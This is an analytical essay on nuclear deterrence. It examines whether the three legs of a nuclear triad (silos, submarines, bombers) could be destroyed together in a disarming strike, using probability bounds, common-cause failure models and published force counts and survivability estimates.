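# Would the legs of a nuclear triad fall together? Correlated and independent success in a disarming strike

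## What a disarming strike must achieve, and why its odds are usually multiplied

A disarming strike, also called a splendid first strike, is a nuclear attack meant to leave its victim unable to inflict unacceptable damage in return. The largest nuclear powers guard against one by spreading their weapons across the three legs of a nuclear triad: land-based missiles, missile submarines and bombers. An attacker has to stop retaliation from all three legs in the same attack.

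Suppose an analyst gives an attacker a 90 per cent chance of destroying a rival's bombers, an 80 per cent chance of destroying its missile silos and a 50 per cent chance of destroying its submarines. The analyst multiplies these probabilities and reports a joint success probability, the chance of destroying all three legs, of 36 per cent. In a hundred such attacks, the bombers would be destroyed in 90, both bombers and silos in 72 (80 per cent of 90), and all three legs in 36 (half of 72). This calculation assumes that the silos are destroyed as often in the 90 attacks that destroy the bombers as in all hundred, and that the submarines are destroyed as often in the 72 attacks that destroy both bombers and silos as in all hundred. This assumption is called independence, which means that learning that one leg fell does not change the probability for another. Without this assumption, the same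 three estimates allow any joint probability from 20 to 50 per cent, as the next section shows.

One obvious reason to doubt the assumption is that an attack may catch bombers on the ground because the victim had no warning, and a victim without warning is also less likely to fire its silo missiles in time. In that case 72 is too low. How accurate the 36 per cent is depends on how many links of this kind exist between the legs of real forces, and how strong they are.

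### What protects each leg

A disarming strike aims to remove the rival's second-strike capability, its ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate devastatingly. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace gave the standard account in an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. Lalwani said a first strike would be suicidal so long as both rivals have this capability. The size of an arsenal matters less than how much of it would survive an attack.

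States protect their nuclear forces in different ways. The United States has kept a triad since the early 1960s, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). Britain relies on submarines alone. Russia and China put some of their land-based missiles on large trucks that move between hiding places. Winter-Levy said this was politically unviable in the United States because the public would not tolerate nuclear missiles on its roads.

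A silo protects its missile by hardening. Everyone knows where it is, but an attacker needs almost a direct hit to destroy it, as Pimpale (2026) points out in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*. Cimbala and Korb (2023), in *Rethinking the US strategic triad*, estimate that an attacker would need two to three warheads per silo. The United States has 450 silos, so attacking them all would take between 900 and 1,350 warheads, or half to three-quarters of Russia's deployed strategic warheads. A land-based missile also takes roughly half an hour to fly between the United States and Russia or China, so a state that detects the attack can fire its silo missiles before the incoming warheads land, which is called launch on warning. Without it, Cimbala and Korb think, an attacker could plausibly threaten most or all of the American silo force.

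Pimpale calls mobile launchers easy to destroy for anyone with accurate, current position data, so they rely on movement and concealment for safety. Crews can park under netting or bridges or in tunnels, drive in short bursts at night or under heavy cloud, and set out decoys. Lalwani described the attacker's task as finding every launcher deep inside enemy territory and hitting them all within minutes or hours, while the defender tries to disrupt the search. In most unclassified models, the attacker then bombards the area where a launcher must be, so better tracking saves warheads as well as time.

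Submarines hide in an ocean of tens of millions of square miles. Seawater is almost opaque to electromagnetic radiation, so radar works much less well against submerged submarines than against aircraft and ships. Searchers must rely mostly on sound, and only low-frequency sound carries far. It arrives distorted and mixed with the noise of the sea, which is increasing as commercial shipping grows. The submarines are also very quiet. According to Winter-Levy, nuclear-powered submarines have such trouble detecting one another that they sometimes collide. This protection covers only submarines at sea, since those in port are large and in known locations.

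Bombers differ from the other two legs because they have little protection on the ground. Ukrainian drones probably destroyed seven of Russia's Tu-95 bombers in June 2025, according to Kristensen and colleagues' *Russian nuclear forces, 2026*. Bombers survive a strike by taking off on warning or by scattering beforehand. Since 2019 American crews have practised moving between many small airfields, some of them in Canada, to give an attacker more targets to hit. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues add in *United States Nuclear Weapons 2026* that dispersal could fail against an enemy with enough long-range weapons to strike many airfields at once. Dispersal also takes time, because American and Russian bombers do not normally carry nuclear weapons and crews have to load the weapons first.

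The odds of destroying each leg therefore depend on when the attack comes. Cimbala and Korb discuss the claim that a few tens of Russian warheads could disable America's bomber bases and submarine ports, along with the command systems that support them. They accept it, in theory, only for an attack without warning. A strike is more likely to follow a political crisis, when both sides would already have raised their alert. The analyst's 90 per cent against bombers applies only to an attack without warning and would have to be lowered for a strike after a crisis.

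People multiply the odds for each leg because the obstacles look unrelated. A more accurate warhead doesn't help against a submarine in mid-ocean, nor does better sonar help against a silo. Cimbala and Korb similarly describe the assumption behind the triad as the idea that a diverse force complicates an enemy's calculations, which they consider true "to some extent".

### The American, Russian and Chinese forces

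The most widely used public counts come from the Federation of American Scientists' Nuclear Notebook, which draws on satellite images, official statements and treaty data. Its 2026 editions on Russia and China are *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* and *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, both by Kristensen, Korda and colleagues. A companion table, *Chinese nuclear forces, 2026* by Kristensen and colleagues, breaks the Chinese force down by missile type. The figures below for American submarines come from the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Nuclear Modernization Programs*.

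| | United States | Russia | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warheads in the military stockpile | about 3,700 | about 4,400 | about 620 |
| Long-range missiles in silos | 400, in 450 silos | 126 | 343 launchers, many without missiles |
| Long-range missiles on mobile launchers | none | 198 | 132 |
| Missile submarines | 14, with about 220 missiles deployed | 13, with 208 missiles | 6, with 72 missiles |
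| Bombers | about 300 warheads at bomber bases | 60 aircraft, about 200 warheads at bases | 20 aircraft |

The United States, Russia and China divide their warheads differently among the legs. The United States has about 970 of its roughly 1,670 deployed strategic warheads at sea, or 58 per cent. Russia has half of its 1,796 on land-based missiles and 39 per cent at sea. In China, land-based missiles account for about 85 per cent of the warheads that the Notebook assigns to particular forces, including the 100 or so for the DF-26, a mobile missile with a range of 4,000 kilometres. An attacker that failed to destroy one leg would therefore leave a very different share of the warheads intact in each country. A single American submarine carries about 90 warheads on average, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. The Notebook's figures imply about 64 for a Russian submarine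 that is not in overhaul and 12 for a Chinese one. Winter-Levy's remark that one escaped submarine is probably enough to deny the attacker any meaningful victory is based on a load of up to 200 warheads, which is more than any of these.

Readiness differs even more. Russia keeps its silo and submarine missiles armed and able to launch within minutes. China seems to store nearly all its warheads apart from their launchers. Kristensen and colleagues think about 34 may have been on missiles in January 2026, but they consider that number quite uncertain. An attacker striking China without warning would therefore care about storage sites at least as much as launchers, unlike an attacker facing the American or Russian triad.

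Of China's 343 silo launchers, 320 are in three new fields, and the Pentagon has reported missiles in only about 100 of those silos, according to the Arms Control Association's *Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity*. Empty silos still help the defender if the attacker cannot tell which ones are empty. The American and Russian numbers could change because New START, the last treaty that capped them, expired in February 2026. Russia could in theory raise its deployed arsenal by up to 60 per cent with warheads it already has, though it has said it will keep to the old limits for now.

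### Three routes to preventing retaliation

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Winter-Levy and Lalwani named two ways to defeat a second strike besides destroying the weapons. An attacker could disable the victim's nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the warning, decision and message systems through which a state orders nuclear use. Or it could build missile defences good enough to stop whatever the victim launches.

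The route through destruction is a conjunction, a task that succeeds only if every part of it does. Winter-Levy listed the parts as every submarine, every mobile launcher and every silo missile. Each leg is also a conjunction. If an attacker had a 95 per cent chance against each of 14 submarines, and the outcomes were independent, it would destroy all of them only 49 per cent of the time. The analyst's modest-looking 50 per cent against the submarine leg therefore requires the attacker to be very likely to destroy any given submarine, unless the boats tend to be found or missed together.

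Multiplying probabilities across a long list of requirements quickly produces a small number. Pimpale lists six that an attacker must meet at once: suppress launch on warning, destroy the submarines, destroy the mobile launchers, destroy the silos, intercept surviving missiles and overcome the taboo on nuclear use. He calls a truly successful strike nearly impossible so far, but attaches no probabilities. A reader who gave each item an 80 per cent chance and multiplied would get 26 per cent. Grouping the same work into three items at 80 per cent each would give 51 per cent. Splitting a task lowers the answer unless the probability for each piece rises to compensate, and the multiplication does not determine how far it should rise.

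In principle, any one of the three routes would be enough, so each additional route raises the attacker's overall chance instead of lowering it, as an additional requirement would. If the attacker has a 20 per cent chance of silencing command as well as the 36 per cent chance of destroying the forces, and the two are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 49 per cent.

In practice, neither of the other routes is a reliable alternative. Cutting off the leadership may not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which the commander opens if he or she concludes that a nuclear strike has destroyed the country. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to trigger retaliation if the leadership appeared to be gone. Missile defence has to track perhaps hundreds of objects moving at 20 times the speed of sound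 and distinguish the warheads from cheap decoys. Winter-Levy cited a possible American cost of $3.5 trillion over 20 years for a system that might stop North Korea's missiles but would not stop Russia's.

The routes are more effective in combination. A cyber attack on command networks might delay the victim's response, as Winter-Levy suggested, and so give the attacker more time to find the submarines and mobile launchers. Missile defence can intercept missiles that survive an imperfect strike; the better the defence, Pimpale writes, the less thorough the strike has to be. Suppose, as a simplification, that a defence has an independent 80 per cent chance of stopping each missile. It has practically no chance of stopping all of a hundred missiles. If the strike leaves only ten, the defence stops them all about one time in nine, and if it leaves two, nearly two times in three. An attacker might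 therefore not need a perfect result on every leg; a later section considers how much success would be enough.

Pimpale argues that the obstacles to a disarming strike have lasted because overcoming them at the scale required was too expensive, not because it was physically impossible. He argues that by the mid-2030s, AI-assisted research could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware by a factor of ten. A state with a large lead in AI could then pursue several of the necessary projects at once, such as satellites that search for submarines and interceptors in orbit. This is a version of the single-cause view, which holds that a general superhuman capability would overcome the obstacles on all legs more or less together.

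On the separate-breakthroughs view, defeating each leg requires its own physical, industrial and operational advances, even with very capable AI. Much of the detail Winter-Levy and Lalwani give supports this view. Software that sorts satellite images of trucks does not make it easier to see through seawater, and missile defences take years to build however good their designers are. But Winter-Levy also allowed that AI might invent methods nobody can now anticipate, and he did not claim to know how those would affect the odds.

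## How links between the legs change the chance of complete success

The single-cause view and the separate-breakthroughs view can agree on the odds against every leg and still disagree widely about the odds of destroying all three. The reason lies in the chain rule, which gives the joint success probability whether or not the legs are linked:

P(all three fall) = P(bombers fall) × P(silos fall, given that the bombers fell) × P(submarines fall, given that the bombers and silos fell)

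The first factor is a per-leg success probability. The second and third are conditional probabilities, each giving the chance of success against one leg if the attacks on the earlier legs have succeeded. If the legs are independent, each conditional probability equals the per-leg probability for that leg, and the formula becomes the product that gave the analyst 36 per cent.

Suppose instead that surprise links the legs. The silos fall in 85 per cent of the attacks that destroy the bombers, and the submarines fall in 60 per cent of the attacks that destroy both. The chance that all three legs fall is then 0.9 × 0.85 × 0.6, or 46 per cent. The analyst's estimates for each leg can stay the same. For example, the silos still fall in 80 per cent of all attacks, because they fall in only 35 per cent of the attacks that the bombers escape.

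Multiplying is also correct if the estimates were already conditional. For example, an analyst's 50 per cent chance of success against the submarines might be the chance *if everything else has worked*. People who list odds for a series of obstacles seldom say whether the odds are conditional, and this ambiguity contributes to the "multiple-stage fallacy", discussed in a later section.

Every pair of legs can be independent without all three being independent together. Suppose two coin tosses decide the attack. The bombers fall if the first coin lands heads, the silos fall if the second lands heads, and the submarines fall if the coins match. Each leg falls half the time, and knowing whether one leg fell doesn't help predict whether any other single leg did. Multiplying the three chances gives 12.5 per cent, but all three legs fall whenever both coins land heads, which happens 25 per cent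 of the time.

In *Dependence in probabilistic modeling, Dempster-Shafer theory, and probability bounds analysis*, a report for Sandia National Laboratories, Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues (2004) call the idea that analysts may ignore dependence one of the "pernicious myths" of risk assessment. They add that even analysts who know better sometimes ignore it because they have no data on it. Nobody has data on full-scale attacks against a triad either, so the question is how much the per-leg estimates can establish on their own.

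### The range that the per-leg odds allow

With the analyst's odds, the joint probability of complete success can lie anywhere from 20 to 50 per cent, depending on how often the legs survive together. In a hundred attacks, the bombers survive 10 times, the silos 20 times and the submarines 50 times, and the survival of any one leg prevents complete success. If no two legs ever survive the same attack, 80 attacks fall short and 20 succeed completely. If the survivals overlap as much as possible, so that the bombers and silos survive only when the submarines do too, 50 attacks fall short and 50 succeed completely.

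For *n* legs with success probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the general rule is:

max(0, p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ − (n − 1)) ≤ P(all fall) ≤ min(p₁, p₂, …, pₙ)

These are the Fréchet bounds, after the mathematician Maurice Fréchet. He proved in 1935 that nobody can narrow them without some information about dependence.

The upper bound matters most for the argument about disarming strikes. Links between the legs cannot raise the chance of destroying all three above the chance of destroying the hardest one. If an attacker has a 5 per cent chance of destroying the submarines, its chance of complete success is at most 5 per cent. Anyone who claims a higher chance has to argue that the submarines are easier to destroy than that, which depends on how well sensors can find them in the ocean.

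Sometimes an analyst knows the direction of the dependence but not its strength. Ferson and colleagues show how knowing the direction narrows the range of the joint probability for two events, and their rule can be applied twice to cover three legs. If success against the bombers can only raise the chance of success against the silos, and success against both can only raise the chance against the submarines, the joint probability lies between 36 and 50 per cent. If these successes can only lower those chances, it lies between 20 and 36 per cent.

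How much is at stake depends on how good the attacker's odds are to begin with. The table gives every leg the same probability.

| Chance against each leg | Lowest joint chance | If independent | Highest joint chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 0.1% | 10% |
| 50% | 0% | 12.5% | 50% |
| 80% | 40% | 51% | 80% |
| 90% | 70% | 73% | 90% |
| 99% | 97% | 97% | 99% |

If an attack has a 10 per cent chance of success against each leg, it has a one in a thousand chance of complete success when the outcomes are independent, and a one in ten chance when they are linked as tightly as possible. The independent figure is close to the lowest possible. An argument that a disarming strike is nearly impossible because several small or modest probabilities multiply to a tiny one is therefore more vulnerable to links between the legs than any other argument that multiplies their probabilities.

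If an attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each leg, dependence between the legs hardly affects its chance of destroying all three, which is always between 97 and 99 per cent. The chance that at least one leg survives can still vary threefold, from 1 to 3 per cent, and an attacker might care about that if one surviving leg could destroy its cities.

The bounds also show why a correlation coefficient can mislead here. One can calculate it by scoring each leg 1 if it falls and 0 if it survives. If a strike has a 90 per cent chance of destroying the bombers and a 50 per cent chance of destroying the submarines, the coefficient cannot exceed 0.33, even if the bombers fall every time the submarines do. A reported correlation of 0.3 would sound weak but be close to the maximum. Ferson and colleagues give a similar case in which the correlation between two events with probabilities of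 0.29 and 0.22 must lie between −0.34 and 0.83.

Uncertainty about the hardest leg to destroy can matter as much as uncertainty about how the legs are linked. If the analyst lowers the estimated chance of success against the submarines from 50 to 10 per cent and keeps the other estimates, the highest possible chance of complete success also falls from 50 to 10 per cent, however the legs are linked.

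### One breakthrough behind several successes

A common cause is the simplest explanation for the strong dependence that the bounds allow. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that the attacker has achieved a breakthrough that works against all three legs. Its chance of success against each leg is 95 per cent with the breakthrough and 10 per cent without it. Suppose also that, in either case, success against one leg is independent of success against the others.

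Each leg's overall probability is an average of the two cases, weighted by how likely they are:

0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.27

An analyst who multiplies 0.27 by itself three times gets 2 per cent. The correct calculation multiplies within each case first and averages afterwards:

0.2 × 0.95³ + 0.8 × 0.1³ = 0.17

The true probability of destroying all three legs is almost nine times the product of their separate probabilities. Nearly all of it comes from the case in which the attacker has the breakthrough, because an attacker without it destroys all three legs only once in a thousand attempts. Ferson and colleagues describe the same effect in engineering, where the risk of a whole system failing can reduce to the risk that one common cause occurs.

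The chain rule gives the same result by taking the legs one at a time. An observer who knows only that the bombers fell should raise the probability of a breakthrough from 20 to 70 per cent, since bombers rarely fall without one. That raises the chance that the silos fall from 27 to 70 per cent. If they do, a breakthrough is 96 per cent likely and the submarines have a 91 per cent chance of falling. Multiplying the bombers' 0.27 by 0.70 and 0.91 gives 17 per cent. The probabilities rise because each success is evidence about what the attacker can do, not because one leg's fall physically causes another's.

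If the shared breakthrough is replaced by three separate ones, each with an independent 20 per cent chance and each useful against only one leg, every leg still has a 27 per cent chance of falling. But multiplying the three legs' chances now gives the exact probability that all of them fall.

| | One shared breakthrough | A separate breakthrough for each leg |
|---|---|---|
| Chance against each leg | 27% | 27% |
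| No leg falls | 58% | 39% |
| One or two legs fall | 24% | 59% |
| All three legs fall | 17% | 2% |

The difference between the two columns is the disagreement between the single-cause and separate-breakthroughs views, expressed in numbers. Deciding which column applies would require finding out whether the advances that threaten one leg would also threaten the others, which even careful study of the submarines, the silos and the bombers one at a time could not show.

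The 17 per cent depends on the breakthrough working against all three legs. If it works against the bombers and silos but leaves the chance against the submarines at 10 per cent, the joint probability falls to 1.9 per cent. A strong common cause across two legs therefore helps an attacker little if the submarines remain hard to find.

The 17 per cent is the estimate of an outsider who doesn't know whether the attacker has the breakthrough. An attacker that knows it has the breakthrough would put its chance of complete success at 86 per cent, and one that knows it doesn't would put it at 0.1 per cent.

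A mixture of cases can also produce negative dependence. Suppose an attacker can concentrate on either the silos or the mobile launchers, and an outsider thinks the two choices equally likely. The attacker has a 90 per cent chance of success against the target it favours and a 30 per cent chance against the other. To the outsider, each target then has a 60 per cent chance of falling, and if the outcomes were independent, the chance that both fall would be 36 per cent. The actual chance is 27 per cent, because the attacker never has good odds against both at once.

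A shortage creates negative dependence between the legs' outcomes only when the outsider is uncertain how the attacker will divide its warheads. A Russian attack on all the American silos, for instance, would leave far fewer warheads for everything else. But if the outsider already knows the division, the shortage only lowers some of the per-leg probabilities of success.

### The beta-factor model

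Safety engineers have dealt with a similar problem for half a century. A reactor has several protective channels, such as duplicate sensors, so that one can fail without causing an accident. The legs of a triad are redundant in the same way, and deterrence fails only if they all fail. In their lecture slides *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, Rausand and Lundteigen credit the nuclear industry with leading work on common-cause failure. They describe the beta-factor model, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975, as perhaps the most widely used approach.

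The model splits a channel's failure rate, λ, into an independent part and a common-cause part. The factor β is the share of the channel's failures that come from the common cause:

λ = (1 − β)λ + βλ

One can also read β as the probability that a given failure, once it has happened, is a common-cause failure. For two identical channels, either of which is enough to keep the system safe, Rausand and Lundteigen give the average probability that both are out of action when needed:

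P ≈ [(1 − β)λτ]² / 3 + βλτ / 2

Here τ is the time between tests that would reveal a hidden failure. The first term covers two separate failures in the same interval, and the second covers a common-cause failure. Because the first term is squared, it is so small that even a modest β makes the second much larger. If each channel has about a 1 per cent chance of failing between tests, λτ is 0.01. With no common cause, both channels are down about once in 30,000 demands. If a tenth of failures share a cause (β = 0.1), both are down about once in 1,900 demands, and the shared cause accounts for 95 per cent of the risk.

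A disarming strike would happen once, so a version for the triad needs probabilities in place of failure rates. If each leg falls with probability *p*, and a share β of that comes from a cause that brings down every leg, then roughly:

P(all three fall) ≈ βp + [(1 − β)p]³

With *p* at 27 per cent, the chance of complete success is 2 per cent when β is zero and 4 per cent when β is 0.1. It reaches 17 per cent, as in the shared-breakthrough example, when β is about 0.63.

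That is far above the values engineers use. The checklist in the international standard IEC 61508 gives 1 to 10 per cent for sensors and for final elements, which are devices such as valves that carry out a safety action. A checklist that Humphreys proposed in 1987 reaches 30 per cent if every answer is as bad as possible, which would put the triad's joint probability at about 9 per cent. Rausand and Lundteigen report criticism that the standard's scores look somewhat arbitrary, so even the engineering values rest partly on judgement. The equipment they describe fails through faults, mistakes and harsh conditions, whereas an enemy looks for shared weaknesses on purpose, so β could be higher for an attack. But the channels in a factory are often copies of the same device, while a bomber and a submarine have very little hardware in common, which could make β lower. It is unclear which difference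 matters more.

The model fits a triad badly in two ways. First, it assumes that a common cause always disables every channel. In the breakthrough example, the attacker still has a 5 per cent chance of failing against each leg, so it destroys all three in only 86 per cent of the cases where it has the breakthrough. Second, the original model assumes identical channels. For channels that differ, Rausand and Lundteigen describe a workaround that gives them all the geometric mean of their failure rates, but they warn that it can produce unrealistic results when the rates are far apart. In the analyst's triad, the geometric mean of 90, 80 and 50 per cent is 71 per cent. With a β close to 1, the model would put the joint probability near 71 per cent, even though it cannot exceed the 50 per cent chance of destroying the submarines.

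The engineers' terms apply to a nuclear triad better than their numbers do. They distinguish the root cause of a failure from the coupling factor, which makes several items vulnerable to that cause and can be a shared design, software, procedure, staff or location. A surprise attack might be a root cause, and reliance on a single warning system might be the coupling factor that exposes both bombers and silos to it. A defender might not be able to prevent the surprise but could add a second warning system.

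However, legs that are designed to be separate may not stay independent in an emergency. Ferson and colleagues point out that components meant to work independently can become dependent in abnormal conditions such as a fire. A nuclear attack would be an extreme case of such conditions.

### Links among the weapons of one leg

The analyst's 50 per cent chance of success against the submarines is already a joint probability, as the earlier example of 14 boats showed. For a fleet of twelve, a 95 per cent chance of finding each boat gives a 54 per cent chance of finding them all if the outcomes are independent. If the attacker relies on one search method that finds either every boat or none, the chance of finding all twelve is 95 per cent.

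Intermediate cases are more plausible. Suppose a method works 96 per cent of the time and, when it works, has a 99 per cent chance of finding each boat. The chance of finding any given boat is still about 95 per cent, and the chance of finding the whole fleet is 85 per cent. Links of this kind seem more likely among sister submarines than between a submarine and a silo, because the boats share a design, procedures and much of their environment, all of which are on Rausand and Lundteigen's list of coupling factors.

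The chance of destroying every leg of the triad cannot be higher than the chance of destroying the hardest leg. But an analyst who calculates that limit by multiplying the odds of destroying each submarine may set it too low, because this method assumes that each loss is independent of the others. The estimate for the whole triad could then be far too small, even if the analyst allows generously for links between the legs.

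The error grows with the number of weapons. If an attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each of 400 silo missiles, and the outcomes are independent, it has a 1.8 per cent chance of destroying them all. Without independence, the bounds allow anything from zero to 99 per cent. Errors shared by the attacker's missiles could change the outcome greatly in either direction, and a later section covers these errors.

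The reassuring result for a highly capable attacker therefore applies only to odds against whole legs. To be sure of a 99 per cent chance of destroying all 400 missiles, however its failures were linked, an attacker could fail against each missile no more than once in 40,000 tries. An attacker relying on weaker odds per missile would have to know how its failures were linked.

### The average number of survivors

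Links don't change the average number of weapons that survive. If each of twelve submarines has a 5 per cent chance of escape, an average of 0.6 submarines escape per attack, whether or not the outcomes are independent, because the average is the sum of the twelve chances.

The spread around that average does change. If the outcomes are independent, no boat escapes in 54 per cent of attacks, one escapes in 34 per cent, and two or more escape in the remaining 12 per cent. If the boats always share the same fate, none escapes in 95 per cent of attacks and all twelve escape in 5 per cent. This link gives the attacker a much better chance of complete success, but also a real chance of complete failure, which is practically impossible when the outcomes are independent.

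Positive links between the legs also make both total destruction and total survival more likely. A crude calculation applies the analyst's odds to the American force, which has about 970 warheads at sea, 400 on land-based missiles and 300 at bomber bases, and treats each leg as either wholly destroyed or wholly intact. An average of 595 warheads survive, however the legs are linked. If the legs are independent, nothing survives in 36 per cent of attacks and everything survives in 1 per cent. With the strongest possible positive link, those figures rise to 50 and 10 per cent.

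The average number of surviving warheads is therefore a poor guide to the chance that a strike destroys them all. Two forces could each have 595 surviving warheads on average but quite different chances that none survive. The spread around the average also matters to a state that hopes to intercept the surviving warheads, as a later section explains.

### Checking a published estimate

Rodriguez (2019), in *Would US and Russian nuclear forces survive a first strike?*, assessed both arsenals leg by leg for the research organisation Rethink Priorities. The warhead counts date from 2018 and 2019, so the estimate is out of date, but it still shows how an analyst can combine estimates for each leg in practice. Rodriguez's main finding was that 990 to 1,500 deployed American warheads would survive a Russian first strike, and 450 to 1,240 Russian warheads would survive an American one.

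Rodriguez gave a range for each type of weapon, based on published studies and her own judgement. Her ranges for Russian weapons are below, with the silo and mobile figures converted from shares destroyed to shares surviving.

| Russian weapons | Share surviving | Warheads, low case | Warheads, high case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submarine missiles | 10–100% | 40 | 430 |
| Bomber weapons | 60–100% | 280 | 470 |
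| Silo missiles | 1–25% | about 5 | about 110 |
| Mobile missiles | 50–90% | about 125 | about 225 |
| Sum | | about 450 | about 1,235 |

The sums match Rodriguez's totals almost exactly. The low total adds the worst case for every type of weapon, and the high total adds the best. The high American figure also adds the best cases, plus an allowance for missile defence. Rethink Priorities corrected that figure from 1,660 to about 1,500 in July 2019, because the original had added 15 per cent of the whole arsenal instead of 15 per cent of the warheads that would otherwise be lost. But the low American estimates in the text add up to about 1,180, which is 190 more than the published total of 990, and the text doesn't explain the gap.

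This arithmetic does not draw values at random, so its inputs are neither independent nor correlated in the statistical sense. In *Modeling Correlation and Dependence Among Intervals*, Ferson and Kreinovich (2006) call the usual assumption behind such calculations "nondependence", which they distinguish from independence. It means that any value in one range may occur with any value in another. The resulting range covers every combination but does not show how likely its ends are.

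If every value within each of the four Russian ranges is equally likely, dependence between the ranges widens the spread of results but leaves the average at about 850 surviving warheads. Nine results in ten fall between about 630 and 1,060 if the ranges vary independently, and between about 490 and 1,200 if they rise and fall together.

Some of the work that Rodriguez drew on does treat warhead failures as independent. A 2001 study by McKinzie and colleagues for the Natural Resources Defense Council gave one American warhead a 39 per cent chance of severely damaging a Soviet silo from the mid-1970s, two warheads 63 per cent and three 77 per cent. These figures follow if each warhead has a separate 61 per cent chance of failing. If a shared fault caused the failures, the second and third warheads would add less to the chance of damage.

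Rodriguez concludes that Russia could still retaliate massively. This holds even if the legs fail together, because hundreds of warheads survive in the low case, where every leg does as badly as its range allows. But it depends on the ranges being wide enough, and she acknowledges leaving out some possibilities, including a secret method of tracking submarines and a cyberattack on early-warning systems. Failed warning would be especially damaging to the Russian low case because about 405 of its 450 surviving warheads belong to bombers, which are vulnerable until they take off, and to mobile launchers, many of which would leave their garrisons only after a warning.

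## How triads were built so that the legs would not fail together, and how well that worked

A third leg adds most to a nuclear force if it would survive whatever destroys the other two. The President's Commission on Strategic Forces (1983), chaired by former national security adviser Brent Scowcroft, explained why American planners expected this of their triad. The Scowcroft Commission, which was asked to recommend how to base the country's land-based missiles, admitted that the triad was partly the result of "an historical evolution", but argued that the legs protected one another.

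### Different problems for the attacker

The Commission thought that separate legs force an enemy to solve separate problems. If the United States had relied on submarines alone, the Soviet Union would have had more reason to concentrate its research on hunting them and more to gain from success. With three legs, a breakthrough against submarines would still leave the silos and bombers. It thought this kind of hedge had already worked, first when confidence in the silos made up for doubts about the bombers, and again by 1983, when the submarines and bombers were making up for doubts about the silos.

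This argument contains two claims about dependence. If defeating each leg takes different tools, an enemy's progress against submarines is weak evidence about its progress against silos, and the legs are close to independent. If the enemy's research budget is also limited, spending heavily to defeat one leg leaves less for the others, which can create the negative dependence described earlier.

The Commission's members also objected to judging each leg in isolation, which had been common. In the 1969 debate over missile defence, strategists disagreed about how many of America's Minuteman silo missiles would survive a Soviet attack. Davis and Schilling (1973), in *All You Ever Wanted To Know About MIRV and ICBM Calculations*, tried to reconstruct their calculations. Even a correct estimate of this kind would not show whether the same attack would catch the bombers.

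The cost of hedging depends on how many legs might fail together. Suppose a state wants to be able to carry out its whole retaliatory mission after losing any one leg. With three legs, each must be able to carry out half the mission, so the state has to buy 150 per cent of what the mission requires. With two legs it has to buy 200 per cent, and with four about 133 per cent. But if one cause could remove two legs of a triad at once, each leg would have to be able to carry out the whole mission alone, and the total would rise to 300 per cent. *On Hedging and TRIAD Force Levels* develops a formal model of this problem and compares the costs of forces with different numbers of legs.

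Counting legs is a poor way to measure diversity. Collins and Severns (1977), in *U.S. Strategic Nuclear Force Options*, a briefing for Congress last updated in 1981, considered ten weapon systems that could form part of a triad. They found serious faults in almost 90 per cent of the 120 possible triads. Some contained only ballistic missiles, so an effective missile shield would weaken all three legs. Others relied too heavily on submarines, which a single breakthrough in anti-submarine warfare could endanger. Only 13 triads looked somewhat attractive, and even those involved difficult compromises.

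Silo and submarine missiles in the existing American triad are protected in very different ways before launch, but they share a weakness after launch, when both have to get past the same missile defences. Two legs can therefore be more independent at one stage of an attack than at another.

### How an attack on one leg warns another

The Commission argued more specifically that differences in flight time would keep the legs from falling together. Soviet submarines near the American coast could hit bomber bases quickly, but their missiles were not accurate enough to seriously threaten silos. Land-based missiles were accurate enough but took much longer to arrive. Soviet planners therefore had to choose between two schedules, each of which would have helped one American leg survive.

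If the attacker timed all its warheads to arrive together, its submarines would have to hold their fire until its land-based missiles were well on their way. The United States would detect the first launches and order its alert bombers to take off within moments, and a very high proportion would escape before the submarine missiles arrived.

The Soviets could instead launch all their missiles together. The submarine missiles would then catch more of the bombers on the ground, but they would explode at the bomber bases more than 15 minutes before the first strikes on the silos. The Commission thought Soviet leaders could have no confidence that the United States would hold back its silo missiles during that time. Nuclear weapons would already have exploded on American soil, so the decision to fire would not depend on trusting radar or satellite warnings.

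The following numbers are invented, but they show how much this conflict could matter.

| Soviet schedule | Bombers fall | Silos fall, given that the bombers fell | Both fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| All warheads arrive together | 20% | 80% | 16% |
| All missiles launch together | 80% | 25% | 20% |

An analyst who studied each leg separately, assuming the best schedule for attacking it, would give the attacker an 80 per cent chance against the bombers and the same against the silos. Multiplying these gives a 64 per cent chance of success against both, more than three times what either schedule can achieve. Even the Fréchet lower bound for two 80 per cent chances is 60 per cent. The true chance can be lower than this bound because the two estimates describe different attacks.

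The second schedule also creates negative dependence within a single attack, because destroying the bombers helps to save the silos. Suppose the early salvo fails to destroy the bombers one time in five, and the Americans, having seen no explosions at their bases, are then slower to fire. If the silos fall in 60 per cent of those attacks and in 25 per cent of the attacks that destroy the bombers, they fall in 32 per cent of attacks overall. This dependence is causal, unlike that in the earlier example of a shared breakthrough, where one leg's fall was only evidence about the attacker.

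The Commission concluded that bombers and silo missiles were "more survivable together" than either was alone. Collins and Severns agreed that scheduling problems made it almost impossible for an attacker to catch both at once. Neither claimed that this protected the submarines, which relied on being hard to find.

The conflict is weaker today, at least in an attack without warning, because it depended on bombers that were armed and ready to take off, and American bombers normally no longer are. If this raises the chance of destroying the bombers in the first schedule from 20 to 90 per cent, the chance of destroying both legs rises from 16 to 72 per cent. The Commission also expected submarine missiles to become accurate enough to threaten silos in the 1990s. An attacker with enough such missiles could strike both legs from close range at nearly the same time and avoid the choice. The legs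 protected each other in 1983 partly because the United States kept bombers ready to take off and Soviet submarine missiles were inaccurate, and both conditions can change while the triad's basic design stays the same.

### Service rivalry and the case against the triad

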